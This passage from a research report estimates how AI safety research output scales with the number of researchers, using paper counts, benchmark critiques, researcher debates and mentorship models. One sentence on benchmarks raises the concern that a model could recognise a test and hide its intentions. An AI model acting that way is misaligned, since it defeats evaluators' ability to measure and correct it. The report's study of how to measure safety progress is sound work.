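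Pollard quotes Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimates that the leading American AI firms' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, gives a similar figure of $40 billion a year and says it depends on two stock-market listings. Global health and animal welfare charities also hope for a share, but even 1% of the founders' $112 billion would roughly match what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so their donations have probably had little effect so far on the number of researchers or papers.

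## Estimating the exponent for AI safety research

No published study seems to have fitted AI safety output to headcount. McAleese's calculation from Lotka's law comes closest, but its linear result follows from its assumptions. Combining existing counts of papers and people gives rough exponents between 1.5 and 4. These figures are only illustrative, because none measures the effect of adding researchers.

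### Exponents from the existing counts

Two dates are enough to calculate an exponent:

β = ln(Y₂/Y₁) / ln(N₂/N₁)

The number of safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS rose from 48 in 2022 to 744 in 2025, a factor of 15.5. McAleese's estimates of technical FTEs rose from 300 to 600. β is therefore ln 15.5 / ln 2, or about 4.0. Taken at face value, this means doubling the number of researchers multiplies the number of papers by about 16.

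Papers linked to known safety organisations, training programmes or funders match McAleese's headcount better. Their number rose 30-fold, from 5 in 2019 to 150 in 2026. There is no headcount for 2026, but seven years of growth at McAleese's fitted rate of 21% a year would multiply headcount by 3.8, which gives a β of ln 30 / ln 3.8, or about 2.5.

ETO's much broader count rose by 312% between 2018 and 2023, to 4.12 times its initial value. Headcount growth of 21% a year would multiply the number of researchers by 2.59 over those five years, which gives a β of about 1.5. With the same headcount growth, the ten-conference count in *Whose Safety?* gives a β of 3.8.

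| Output (illustration only) | Growth in output | Growth in headcount | β | Yearly headcount growth that would make β equal 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers at three conferences, 2022–2025 | ×15.5 | ×2 | 4.0 | 149% |
| Safety papers at ten conferences, 2020–2025 | ×37.7 | ×2.59 | 3.8 | 107% |
| Papers linked to safety organisations, 2019–2026 | ×30 | ×3.80 | 2.5 | 63% |
| ETO's safety articles, 2018–2023 | ×4.12 | ×2.59 | 1.5 | 33% |

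### Why these exponents don't measure returns to headcount

The main problem is that the papers and the headcounts cover different people. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* examined papers on AI safety and ethics at twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025, and identified 9,634 people whose papers in that set were all about safety. That is about 16 people for every technical FTE in McAleese's 2025 estimate. Only 1,233 of the 9,634 had more than one such paper, so many are probably students or machine learning researchers who don't work for a safety organisation.

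If the number of authors grew as fast as the number of papers, β would be 1. For example, if the 48 papers from 2022 had 200 authors and the 744 from 2025 had 3,100, papers per author would be the same in both years. The exponent of 4 would then come entirely from comparing the growth in papers with the growth in staff at organisations where most of the authors don't work.

The result also depends heavily on where researchers publish. Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* collected papers motivated by the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society drastically. They found 73 technical papers from 17 safety organisations in 2019 and 50 in 2020. Over the same year, safety papers at the three conferences rose from 9 to 26. If headcount grew by 21%, β is −2.0 using the organisations' papers and 5.6 using the conference papers.

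Riedel and Deibel could not explain the fall, but the possible causes they mention include the pandemic, papers their search had not yet found, and a shift towards blog posts. The number of papers from all organisations fell less, from 92 to 82, and the total rose when they included blog posts.

McAleese's overestimates for early years also inflate β by making headcount growth look slower than it was. If headcount grew by 40% a year between 2019 and 2026, the exponent for papers linked to safety organisations falls from 2.5 to 1.4. There were also so few of these papers in 2019 that three more would have reduced the exponent from 2.5 to 2.2.

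Other changes increased the number of papers at the same time. When headcount doubles, anything else that doubles the number of counted papers adds 1 to β. The exponent of 4.0 for the three conferences could therefore shrink as follows:

| Correction | Remaining β |
|---|---|
| None | 4.0 |
| The conferences accepted 2.45 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022 | 2.7 |
| AI tools doubled each researcher's output | 1.7 |
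| The share of safety work that researchers publish at these conferences doubled | 0.7 |

Only the first correction uses a measured number, and it may be too large, since the conferences grew partly because there were more researchers. The second uses the upper end of most of the survey results that Cunningham's team collected. The third is a guess. Still, plausible assumptions can turn strongly rising returns into falling ones.

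### A better test with public data

The three-conference dataset is public and links each safety paper to a page that lists its authors, so an analyst could count those authors instead of relying on a separate headcount.

The simplest test, comparing the number of safety papers each year with the number of unique authors, would probably give an exponent close to 1 whatever happened to productivity. If most people put their name on only one safety paper a year, papers per author depend mostly on team size, which changes slowly. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) reports that the average AI paper had 2.1 authors in 1990 and 4.2 in 2021, growth of about 2.3% a year. At that rate, the rise from 9 safety papers in 2019 to 744 in 2025 would give a β of 0.97.

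Weighting authors by the share of their papers that are on safety would bring the count closer to full-time equivalents. The dataset includes all 55,794 papers that the conferences accepted, so someone with one safety paper and four others in a year could count as a fifth of a safety researcher. This would still miss people who published nothing and work that appeared outside these conferences.

The dataset covers only eight years, and the last one lacks NeurIPS. A missing conference can greatly change a year's paper count. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* shows a drop in papers in one subfield in 2012 because some conferences did not take place that year. Using only ICLR and ICML would make the years comparable.

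Even with complete data, eight data points can't separate the effect of more people from that of anything else that grew steadily. If the number of authors doubled every year, give or take 10%, and the number of papers varied randomly by about 15%, fitting papers against authors alone would give β with a margin of error of about ±0.08. But that estimate would include the effects of better tools and larger conferences. Adding a yearly trend to account for these would widen the margin to about ±1.4, so an estimate of 1 would be compatible with true values of both 0 and 2.

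Small samples can also produce striking patterns by chance. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared two safety benchmarks and found a correlation of −0.64 among seven AI models but +0.02 among 18. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

**Comparing topics.** The dataset divides safety papers into 17 topics, so an analyst could also test whether larger topics have more papers per author. All topics in a given year share the same conferences and mostly the same tools. Combining topics and years would make use of this:

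log Y = a + d + β log N

Y is the number of papers on a topic in a given year, and N is the number of authors, weighted as above. The term a varies by topic and accounts for permanent differences between topics, such as whether the work needs large experiments. The term d varies by year and accounts for changes that affect all topics equally.

This would give up to 136 data points (17 topics over eight years), but many would be empty. The nine papers from 2019 can cover at most nine topics, and five topics have fewer than ten papers over the whole period. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the analyst should use a method designed for counts, such as Poisson regression, and merge the smallest topics. The estimate could still be too high, because a breakthrough both makes papers easier to write and attracts researchers.

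The AI-assigned topic labels add further uncertainty. *Whose Safety?* used a similar method to decide whether safety or ethics was a main aim of each paper, and had a second model repeat the check on a sample. The two models agreed about 85% of the time, but because most papers passed the check, the models would often have agreed by chance. The topic analysis should be repeated with labels from a second model.

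**Following organisations.** For a third test, an analyst could ask safety organisations for their staff numbers in each past year, ideally in full-time equivalents, and compare these with their papers. This would come closer to answering the question that funders ask. The analyst would need to allow for the delay between hiring someone and publishing their work, and include spending on computing power.

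The result would also depend on how papers are credited. Google DeepMind is named on 107 papers in the dataset but led only 42 of them. Riedel and Deibel split the credit for a joint paper equally between the organisations involved, which avoids counting it twice but only roughly reflects who did the work. The result would apply to growth within organisations, whereas a field also grows by adding new ones.

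An exponent above 1 would mean little if any group of papers that grew this fast had the same exponent. The analyst could test this with a null model by picking papers at random from all those accepted, as many each year as there were safety papers, and calculating β for the random set. Repeating this a thousand times would show the range of β to expect from chance and from the growth of the conferences. *Mind the Gap!* similarly shuffled labels between authors to check that its results on collaboration were not due to chance.

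The expected value isn't exactly 1, because a sample that includes a larger share of all papers is more likely to include several by the same person. Among researchers with ten accepted papers a year, those who appear in the sample will have an average of 1.01 papers in it if each paper has a 0.3% chance of being included, as in 2019, and 1.30 if the chance is 6%, as in 2025. Papers per author rise even though nobody has become more productive. Random papers also lack the close collaborations of a real field, so a second comparison should use other machine learning topics that grew about as fast as safety.

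The three tests would support different conclusions:

| Test | β clearly above the null model | β close to the null model | β clearly below the null model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly authors | Each author produces more, but the cause could be better tools | Papers grew because more people wrote them | Each paper takes more people |
| Topics | Larger topics are more productive, or productive topics attract people | A topic's size makes little difference | Large topics are crowded or need bigger teams |
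| Organisations | Staff become more productive as organisations grow, unless computing power explains it | New staff add papers in proportion | Supervision, coordination or computing power limits output |

### What paper and citation counts leave out

Even a perfect estimate of this kind would measure growth in papers rather than progress on safety, and the papers are concentrated in a few topics. Of the 2,182 safety papers in *Whose Safety?*, 72% are about interpretability, red-teaming (attacking models to find weaknesses) or alignment training. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, are about control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk.

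The paper describes those 28 as the field's research on catastrophic risk, but this understates how much work is relevant, because each paper has only one main topic and research on interpretability or alignment training could also help prevent catastrophes. Still, if newcomers mostly join the largest topics, the number of papers could grow in proportion to headcount while some important problems get almost no attention.

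The safety papers also use a narrow range of evaluation methods. Almost 94% use automated metrics, while 0.8% use evidence from deployed systems and 0.4% audit a system. Many may therefore describe techniques that nobody has tested in real use.

Paper counts also miss work that companies keep private. ETO says its data leave out non-public research. This omission can bias β if companies employ a growing share of the field. Suppose 400 researchers outside companies publish one paper a year each, while 200 inside companies do equally good work but publish half as many papers each. Together they publish 500 papers. If the field doubles to 600 researchers outside companies and 600 inside, it publishes 900. The fitted β is 0.85, although nobody has become less productive. The missing work may also be unusually valuable, since company researchers can apply it directly to the models that people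 use.

Counting citations doesn't solve these problems. Riedel and Deibel point out that a citation count at best measures how much researchers discuss a paper. They add that papers at the edge of the field, such as ones on autonomous vehicles, can dominate the rankings because they have a wider audience.

Citation trends are hard to interpret. In ETO's data, the average safety article had 33 citations for 2017–2022 and 28 for 2018–2023, while the average for all AI research stayed at 16. The number of safety articles jumped in 2023, so more of them were too new to have many citations. The field could also have started to produce less influential work as it grew.

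### Safety benchmarks

Benchmarks seem to measure safety more directly, because they test how models behave. However, models can score better on a safety benchmark just because they have become more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested this by combining the results of 12 capability benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 26 chat models. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking by capability:

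| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | It shows less stereotyping | 0.29 |
| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids harm and power-seeking in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

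For comparison, capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. TruthfulQA and ETHICS were therefore about as good at measuring general capability as tests designed for that purpose.

If we used TruthfulQA to measure the field's output, scores would rise as companies trained better models, even if safety researchers achieved nothing. Since the number of safety researchers was also rising, β would be positive. Scores on the sycophancy test, however, would tend to fall as models improved, so β could be negative even if researchers had prevented a much larger fall.

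Ren and colleagues note that a benchmark can have a low correlation with capability and still be poor. It may measure something unrelated to safety, or measure very little. Their study used models from 2024 and earlier, but later studies have found similar problems in larger samples.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank models similarly. Those for capabilities such as reasoning mostly did, but those for refusing harmful requests, detecting unsafe content and avoiding bias often had correlations near or below zero with others of the same kind. The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

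A test's format sometimes mattered more than its subject. In one analysis, a shared scoring format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. Desai and colleagues ranked models by their accuracy on BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark that asks questions about social situations, and the ranking matched reasoning benchmarks better than other bias benchmarks. A model can fail BBQ's ambiguous questions because it is biased or because it reasons poorly.

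Desai and colleagues caution that weak correlations don't prove the benchmarks are bad, because safety may consist of several unrelated qualities. That would still be a problem for estimating β, because the field could have a different exponent for each quality.

Wang and colleagues found that three safety benchmarks for AI agents also ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama-3.1-8B ranked safest on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. But on R-Judge, which tests whether models can spot unsafe behaviour in records of other agents, it correctly identified only 4% of the harmless records as harmless. AgentHarm's score doesn't distinguish between refusing a task and failing at it, so a weak model can look safe.

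A program that labelled every record "unsafe" would score 0.69 on R-Judge's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested. Scores could therefore improve because models label more records "unsafe", whether or not they are.

Many benchmarks also ignore how serious or common a problem is. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* Of these, 81% test only for risks that the designers had already defined, and 79% mainly report how often a model passes or fails. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish between more and less severe harm. A field could therefore improve its scores for years by preventing minor, familiar failures.

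### Better measures of output

One improvement would be to multiply each failure rate by how often the situation occurs in real use, as Yu and colleagues propose. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm, which made up 0.05% of real conversations, and 95.1% of hateful or toxic requests, which made up 0.14%. The expected number of failures is therefore about 11 and 69 per million conversations, respectively. Weighting these by severity would give a rough estimate of harm. But the method doesn't work for catastrophes that have never happened, because there is no record of how often they occur. The estimate would also change whenever people used AI differently, even if safety methods stayed the same.

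Researchers could separate safety progress from capability by keeping the model fixed. They could apply the best published safety methods from each year to one open model and measure how often the same team of attackers succeeded with the same budget. Any improvement would come from the methods. Erdil and colleagues' work on chess used a similar idea, with playing strength held fixed. But an old model may not be capable of the behaviour that worries researchers most, such as recognising a test and hiding its intentions. Methods that work on it may also fail on newer models.

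Another option is to count how many published methods AI companies use. This would exclude papers that nobody applies, and it would include company research if companies disclosed it. But companies may prefer methods that are cheap or make their products more popular, and they may keep the most important ones secret. It can also take years for a company to adopt a method, so recent research would look unproductive.

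Experts could instead judge the research directly. A panel could read a random sample of papers from each year, with the dates removed, and compare pairs of papers to decide which did more to reduce risk. Funders could then estimate how the total value of research, not just the number of papers, changed with headcount. The panel could also identify duplicates, which paper counts miss. This would be expensive, and experts would often disagree, as they did about the research proposals in Baig and colleagues' test. They may also overrate ideas that later became fashionable.

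All of these measures still require a choice of scale, and that choice can determine the answer. Suppose 100 researchers reduce the success rate of attacks on a fixed model from 20% to 10% in one year, and 200 researchers reduce it from 10% to 5% in the next:

| Measure of a year's progress | First year (100 researchers) | Second year (200 researchers) | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the success rate | 10 percentage points | 5 percentage points | −1 |
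| Number of times the success rate halved | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Increase in the average number of attempts per successful attack | 5 | 10 | 1 |

The same results show negative, zero or linear returns, depending on the unit of measurement. The first measure makes sense if harm is proportional to the number of successful attacks, while the third makes more sense if the aim is to make attacks too expensive to attempt. A funder therefore has to decide what kind of safety matters before estimating how quickly more researchers would produce it.

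## What AI safety researchers and employers say about adding people

People who work in AI safety know things that can't be learned from counting papers, such as whether a new colleague sped up a project, or whether an employer rejected good applicants because nobody had time to supervise them. But they can't see how the field would have done with half or twice as many people, and most know only part of the field well. Many also have a stake in the answer. Theorists tend to want more theory, and training programmes rely on donors who think the field needs more trained people.

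### Whether alignment researchers "stack"

In 2023 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that a team four times as large doesn't finish the job in about a quarter of the time. According to Soares, each talented newcomer with a vision of how to solve alignment seems to start a separate line of research. His examples include Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and John Wentworth, who he says don't speed each other up much.

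Soares thinks this happens because there are so many possible approaches. Few people have an intuition strong enough to follow one, and two such people rarely share an intuition. He gives a deliberately crude example in which every leading researcher's approach would work, but only after 30 years of study. If one researcher starts today and 99 more join next year, the first solution still arrives in 30 years, even though the number of papers might rise a hundredfold.

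Soares accepts that extra people can help. Assistants and operations staff might make a leading researcher about twice as fast, and a leader occasionally finds one or two like-minded colleagues. In practice, approaches also take different amounts of time, so starting more of them should bring the first success sooner, though less than proportionally. Soares had tried and failed in several ways to get research leaders to work in the same direction, but accepted that others might succeed.

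Differences in how long attempts take may matter more than Soares allows. One commenter replied that independent attempts shorten the wait as much as perfect stacking would, if each attempt is as likely to succeed in one year as in any other. Another simulated attempts whose results vary enormously and found that the best result improved roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. But that commenter agreed with Soares that if every approach takes some minimum time, adding attempts can't remove it. Nobody knows how long the quickest workable approach to alignment would take.

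Separate approaches can also help each other indirectly. If ten earlier approaches have failed and each would take a year to rule out, a newcomer who reads about them saves ten years. Soares partly agrees, because the right approach may be one that only people who grew up with the failures of earlier ones can recognize. But this help passes from one generation to the next, so a larger first generation wouldn't necessarily speed it up.

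Another commenter blamed the field's habits. Academic journals push researchers to build on earlier results, while readers of AI safety forums reward people for inventing their own concepts. If that is the main cause, returns could improve without the problem itself changing.

Soares's evidence is narrow. It consists mostly of impressions of a handful of theorists, and he measures success by the time to a complete solution, so a method that made AI systems somewhat safer would not count as progress.

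### Whether newcomers choose easier problems

Soares worries that leading researchers all go in different directions. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), Wentworth argues that most AI safety researchers have gone in the wrong direction by choosing easy problems rather than ones that could decide whether humanity survives.

Wentworth describes two imaginary newcomers. Alice works on getting AI systems to reveal what they know, realises after a few months that she has made no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge their answers. He soon has small but visible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him, though it is hard to tell whether the results matter.

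Wentworth also thinks that many people turn away from a hard problem within seconds of seeing no way to start, then justify the decision. AI companies reinforce this pattern because a company that wants to build powerful AI quickly will prefer safety theories that allow it to continue.

This kind of selection would make the field less effective, but wouldn't by itself produce diminishing returns. Suppose 100 people join, half to work on hard problems and half on easy ones. After a year, 10% of the first group and 80% of the second have enough results to keep their funding. That leaves 5 people on hard problems and 40 on easy ones. If 200 people join instead, 10 remain on hard problems, so work on them still grows in proportion to headcount. The scaling exponent (β) for hard problems falls below 1 only if funders favor quick results more as the field grows, or if later recruits are less able.

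Wentworth does think recruits are part of the problem. Student clubs linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, have supplied many ordinary science and engineering undergraduates. Wentworth believes hard alignment problems require roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc.

A comment on *The Field of AI Alignment* disputes this with figures from MATS, a programme that pairs trainee AI safety researchers with mentors. Only about 20% of participants in its last four or so cohorts were undergraduates, and about half of the people it accepts are working professionals. These figures undermine Wentworth's account of where recruits come from, but don't show whether the recruits can solve the hard problems.

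Wentworth assumes that most of the field works on easy problems, and refers doubters to other posts. In the same thread, the researcher Leo Gao replied that most work in any field is poor and that important work can look superficial at first. Gao said that many language researchers had dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching, and that a paper on how models improve with scale went almost unnoticed when it came out. Wentworth answered that the most popular work in alignment is poor too, but agreed that interpretability might be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have.

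Researchers also disagree about which problems are the hard ones. Another commenter pointed out that Christiano listed 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky. Most people's views of the problem must therefore be wrong, and those who refuse to give up may spend years on an irrelevant question. According to a later review of Wentworth's post, much of what Wentworth criticises is a sensible preference for problems that people can solve.

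### Whether more people would try more directions

One forum author argued that slow progress so far may only mean that few people have tried. By the author's count, the field then had about 150 full-time technical researchers, up from about five a decade earlier. The author reasoned that important discoveries usually take thousands of scientists and several decades, so nobody should have expected such a small group to solve alignment. More people would also start more research programmes, which would raise the chance that one of them is right.

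A critic replied that growth seemed to have had the opposite effect. Almost all the programmes in a recent overview of the field were at least five years old, although the field had grown a lot since then. Newcomers need guidance, so they join existing programmes. Leading researchers had also told the critic that their intellectual environment got worse as people with less background arrived. The critic expected 10,000 people with today's confused understanding of alignment to pursue metrics that have little to do with progress. The author suggested that the critic's circle had become so pessimistic about alignment that any new programme would look bad to them.

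The critic's and Soares's seemingly contradictory complaints can both be right if a few leaders start programmes and most other people join them. If 5% of researchers start a programme, a field of 100 has five programmes and a field of 1,000 has 50, so β for the number of programmes is 1. If the share falls to 1% as the field grows to 1,000, there are only ten programmes, and β is 0.3.

Some forum users expect logarithmic returns, as Cotton-Barratt did. One guessed that returns are logarithmic at every size, except perhaps for slightly rising returns over the first $100 million or 100 people. Another thought logarithmic returns were reasonable and had assumed them in cost-effectiveness estimates, but only for the first $3 billion or so.

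AI safety has had more than 100 people for years, so any early period of rising returns is probably over. Coefficient Giving's actual and expected commitments for 2024–2026 alone total about half of the $3 billion. The two users' agreement is weak evidence, though, because one was guessing and the other had built the assumption into a model.

### Whether experiments divide more easily than theory

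Soares expects some research to be much easier to divide among people than other research. In another simplified example, alignment takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 consist of five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. Forty people could finish everything in 25 years, with four on the long pieces and 36 on the rest. Up to 40 people, doubling the number halves the time, but adding more people after that doesn't shorten it.

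As a rule of thumb, Soares considers research on how existing AI systems behave easier to divide among people than work that needs new concepts. Many people can make observations at once, but researchers may have to learn a flawed theory thoroughly before anyone can replace it.

Most published safety research now seems to be the kind that Soares considers easier to divide, since nearly all the safety papers in *Whose Safety?* use automated metrics. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) predicts that this kind of work will succeed where elaborate mathematics won't, because nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments and rough intuition.

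Employers' hiring needs also suggest that experiments are easy to divide among more people. MATS interviewed 31 people in the field for *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024). The largest AI companies wanted experienced "Iterators", people who are good at running experiments, to clear a backlog. New staff would therefore have useful-looking work straight away, but the experiments at the bottom of the list may be less valuable than those at the top.

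Experiments can still depend on each other. Suppose a project needs 60 experiments that each take one person a week. If the experiments are independent, 60 people can finish in a week. If researchers need the results of each five experiments to plan the next five, the project takes at least 12 weeks, and adding a sixth person doesn't shorten it. A shortage of computing power could impose a similar limit.

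Work on commercial products is probably harder to divide. MATS explains in a report on later interviews that engineers who build safety methods into a company's models have to reduce harmful outputs without making the models worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. One engineer's change can therefore undo another's, and people outside the company can't do the work.

If alignment needs both experiments and new concepts, rapid growth in experimental papers is little help in predicting when the slower conceptual work will finish. The pieces of work in Soares's example take 25 years on the assumption that humans do the thinking. Hiring can't shorten them, but AI systems that could do conceptual work faster than people might.

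### Many research fellows, few supervisors

An April 2026 review of recent writing on AI safety hiring estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships in 2026. Many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

MATS reports that 80% of its participants from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. If the same were true of all fellows, the 2026 programmes would bring between 1,600 and 2,000 people into the field, more than the roughly 1,100 full-time equivalents McAleese counted in the whole field in 2025. The real number is probably much lower, since some people may attend several fellowships and the reviewer doubts that short or remote programmes do as well as MATS.

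Employers may not have room for that many beginners. In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies. Those at technical organisations described a shortage of senior people to supervise others. Each senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops, so organisations mostly hire people who can work independently from the start. They also prefer candidates whom trusted colleagues have worked with, because a bad hire would take up scarce supervision time.

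Teichman describes the report as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study. MATS chose the organisations and has an interest in the result, since it trains researchers and was asking for donations when it published the report. MATS had also not systematically checked how accurate the predictions from its 2024 interviews had been. But the reported shortage of supervisors doesn't simply favour MATS's work, since it suggests that training more beginners may be less useful than it seems.

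A rough calculation supports the idea that supervision is scarce. MATS plans to run cohorts of at least 100 fellows and 50 mentors three or more times a year, according to its job advertisement *Program Talent Manager*. With two fellows per mentor and three cohorts a year, 2,000 to 2,500 fellows a year would need about 330 to 420 mentors at any one time. McAleese counted only about 600 technical full-time equivalents in 2025, although many mentors may work at universities or companies that the count largely misses.

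Research managers could relieve some of the pressure, because they can help people plan and finish projects without being outstanding researchers themselves. The April 2026 review lists them among the hardest people to find. The 2024 interviews suggest the need for them depends on an organisation's size. Technical organisations with fewer than ten staff mainly wanted Iterators, while growing ones with 10 to 30 also prioritised "Amplifiers", who are good at communication and management.

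On the podcast Into AI Safety, Ryan Kidd of MATS called recruiting Amplifiers the low-hanging fruit of field-building. MATS was still looking for managers in October 2026. In its job listing *Research Manager* (2026), MATS asks for two to five years' experience, which can be in project management or mentoring instead of technical research.

Cautious hiring, as well as a lack of supervisors, may explain why so few applicants get jobs. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people from organisations or talent programmes. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. One hiring manager regularly saw at least 20 candidates per round who looked qualified to advance. Yet positions stayed open for months, and some employers would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire. One senior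 candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team.

These professionals had an average of 15 years' experience, so a lack of supervisors doesn't easily explain why employers hesitated. Some employers may have hesitated because they can't judge experience gained in other fields. But most of the interviewees contacted the researchers after reading an earlier article about hiring problems, so people with bad experiences were probably more likely to take part. Many came from law, policy or operations and couldn't have supervised technical research. MATS found that some larger organisations had the capacity to take on more people but couldn't because of internal limits on headcount.

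### How a mentor shortage lowers output

Suppose a senior researcher produces two useful results a year and can supervise three juniors. A supervised junior produces one result a year, and an unsupervised junior produces a quarter of one. The table compares three ways in which a field of 400 people could double:

| | Seniors | Juniors | Results a year | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 300 | 500 | – |
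| Only juniors join | 100 | 700 | 600 | 0.26 |
| Seniors and juniors both double | 200 | 600 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Both double, but harder problems cut everyone's output by a quarter | 200 | 600 | 750 | 0.58 |

When only juniors join, they produce little because nobody has time to supervise them. Another senior researcher would then be unusually valuable, adding two results directly and raising the combined output of three unsupervised juniors by 2.25. But when good problems are running out, a new senior researcher adds less than existing ones used to.

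A mentor shortage can ease as juniors gain experience, while a shortage of good problems tends to get worse as researchers solve the easier ones. If people can supervise others after four years and nobody leaves, the number of seniors equals the size of the whole field four years earlier. At 26% annual growth, the upper end of the range for technical AI safety, there would be 1.5 juniors per senior. There would be four at 50% growth, and 15 if the field doubled every year. If each senior can supervise three juniors, the field could grow by up to 41% a year without leaving anyone unsupervised.

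Hiring difficulties alone don't show whether the field lacks supervisors or good problems, because good supervisors also supply ideas. Teichman's interviewees considered "research taste", the ability to find promising questions and scope projects, perhaps the most important skill and one of the hardest to teach. A junior researcher without a mentor may therefore have nothing worthwhile to work on even if the field has plenty of good problems.

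AI tools could make senior researchers even scarcer. The interviewees said experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while beginners often accept it and produce work that someone has to rewrite. If the senior people who supervise juniors also have to check the work of AI agents, they will have less time for each. Employers expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. Most of the technical organisations also expected "Connectors", people who create new research programmes, to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more of the experiments.

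## What each answer would mean for growing the field

Suppose a field has 600 researchers, about the number of technical staff that McAleese counted in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), and they produce 1,200 useful results a year. A funder could pay for 60 more researchers at $300,000 each, or $18 million a year. The scaling exponent (β) determines how much output the money would buy:

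| β | Rise in output | Extra results a year | Cost per extra result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.9% | 23 | $780,000 |
| 0.75 | 7.4% | 89 | $200,000 |
| 1 | 10% | 120 | $150,000 |
| 1.1 | 11.1% | 133 | $140,000 |
| 1.3 | 13.2% | 158 | $110,000 |

The cost per result is only about a quarter lower at an exponent of 1.3 than at 1, but it is almost four times as high at 0.2 as at 0.75. It is therefore more useful for a funder to know whether returns fall steeply than whether they are slightly above or below proportional.

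Whether the funder should hire depends on what else the $18 million could buy. Suppose spending it on compute for the existing researchers would raise output by 5%, or 60 results at $300,000 each. Hiring is then the better choice if β is above about 0.51. That includes a β of 0.75, even though returns are falling, but not 0.2. If compute would instead raise output by 15%, it would be better than hiring even at a β of 1.3. Knowing whether β is above or below 1 is therefore not enough to decide whether to grow the field.

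Coefficient Giving makes comparisons of this kind. In a comment on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), one of its grantmakers explains that an organisation may perform well and have good uses for more money but still not get it, because the extra spending would return less than Coefficient requires.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

If researchers duplicate each other's work, the cheapest remedy may be to tell them what others are doing. In the earlier example, 100 researchers choosing at random from 100 problems covered only about 63. A shared list of projects would let them cover all 100, a bigger gain than doubling their number. Another 100 researchers would then need new problems. Kidd (2025), in *AI safety undervalues founders*, suggests programmes that help people develop new research agendas, and prizes for ideas. Some overlap is still worth keeping, because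 a second team can catch the first team's mistakes.

If supervisors are scarce, senior hires are worth much more than junior ones. In the model of a mentor shortage, another senior researcher adds 4.25 results a year and an unsupervised junior adds 0.25, so the senior would be the better hire at up to 17 times the cost. Research managers can also help. Kairos (2026), which trains people to enter the field, plans to hire some to support the less experienced mentors in SPAR, its research training programme.

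If a shortage of compute is limiting output, the field needs more compute rather than more researchers. Suppose 20 researchers could run 40 experiments a month but have enough compute for only 25. Hiring five more people would add nothing, while buying compute for the other 15 experiments would raise output by 60%. Beyond 40 experiments, the number of researchers becomes the limit, and more compute adds nothing.

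When steps have to happen in sequence, starting early helps most. Six steps of two years each take 12 years, so researchers who need the result in 15 years have to begin within three. Hiring more people in the tenth year can't make up for a late start. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this serial depth in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). Ord is less certain of it than of the other reasons for early work, because the examples from business involve a couple of years at most. AI could shorten the steps. In a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd suggests that AI systems could compress decades of technical work into a short period, and that research done now would make it easier to hand the rest over to them.

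None of these remedies helps much if the remaining problems are harder. The funder then has to decide whether further results are worth their higher cost.

### Many small groups or a few large ones

The same budget can also buy different amounts of research depending on how the funder divides people into groups. In the biology groups that Cook and colleagues studied, the leader was associated with about 10.1 papers over five years and each other member with 1.9. Suppose a funder has enough money to employ 100 leaders for five years and no one else. Instead, it could pay for small groups with three junior members each, or large groups with 12. The table shows how many papers each plan would produce:

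| Cost of a junior (leader = 1) | Small groups | Large groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,215 | 1,495 |
| 0.2 | 988 | 968 |
| 0.5 | 632 | 470 |
| 0.75 | 486 | 329 |

Large groups produce more only below a cost of about 0.19, and juniors in AI safety probably cost far more than that. Kairos advertises base salaries of $140,000 to $195,000 for its senior roles and $105,000 to $145,000 for generalists, a ratio of about 0.75. (These are jobs running programmes, so they are only a rough guide to researchers' pay.)

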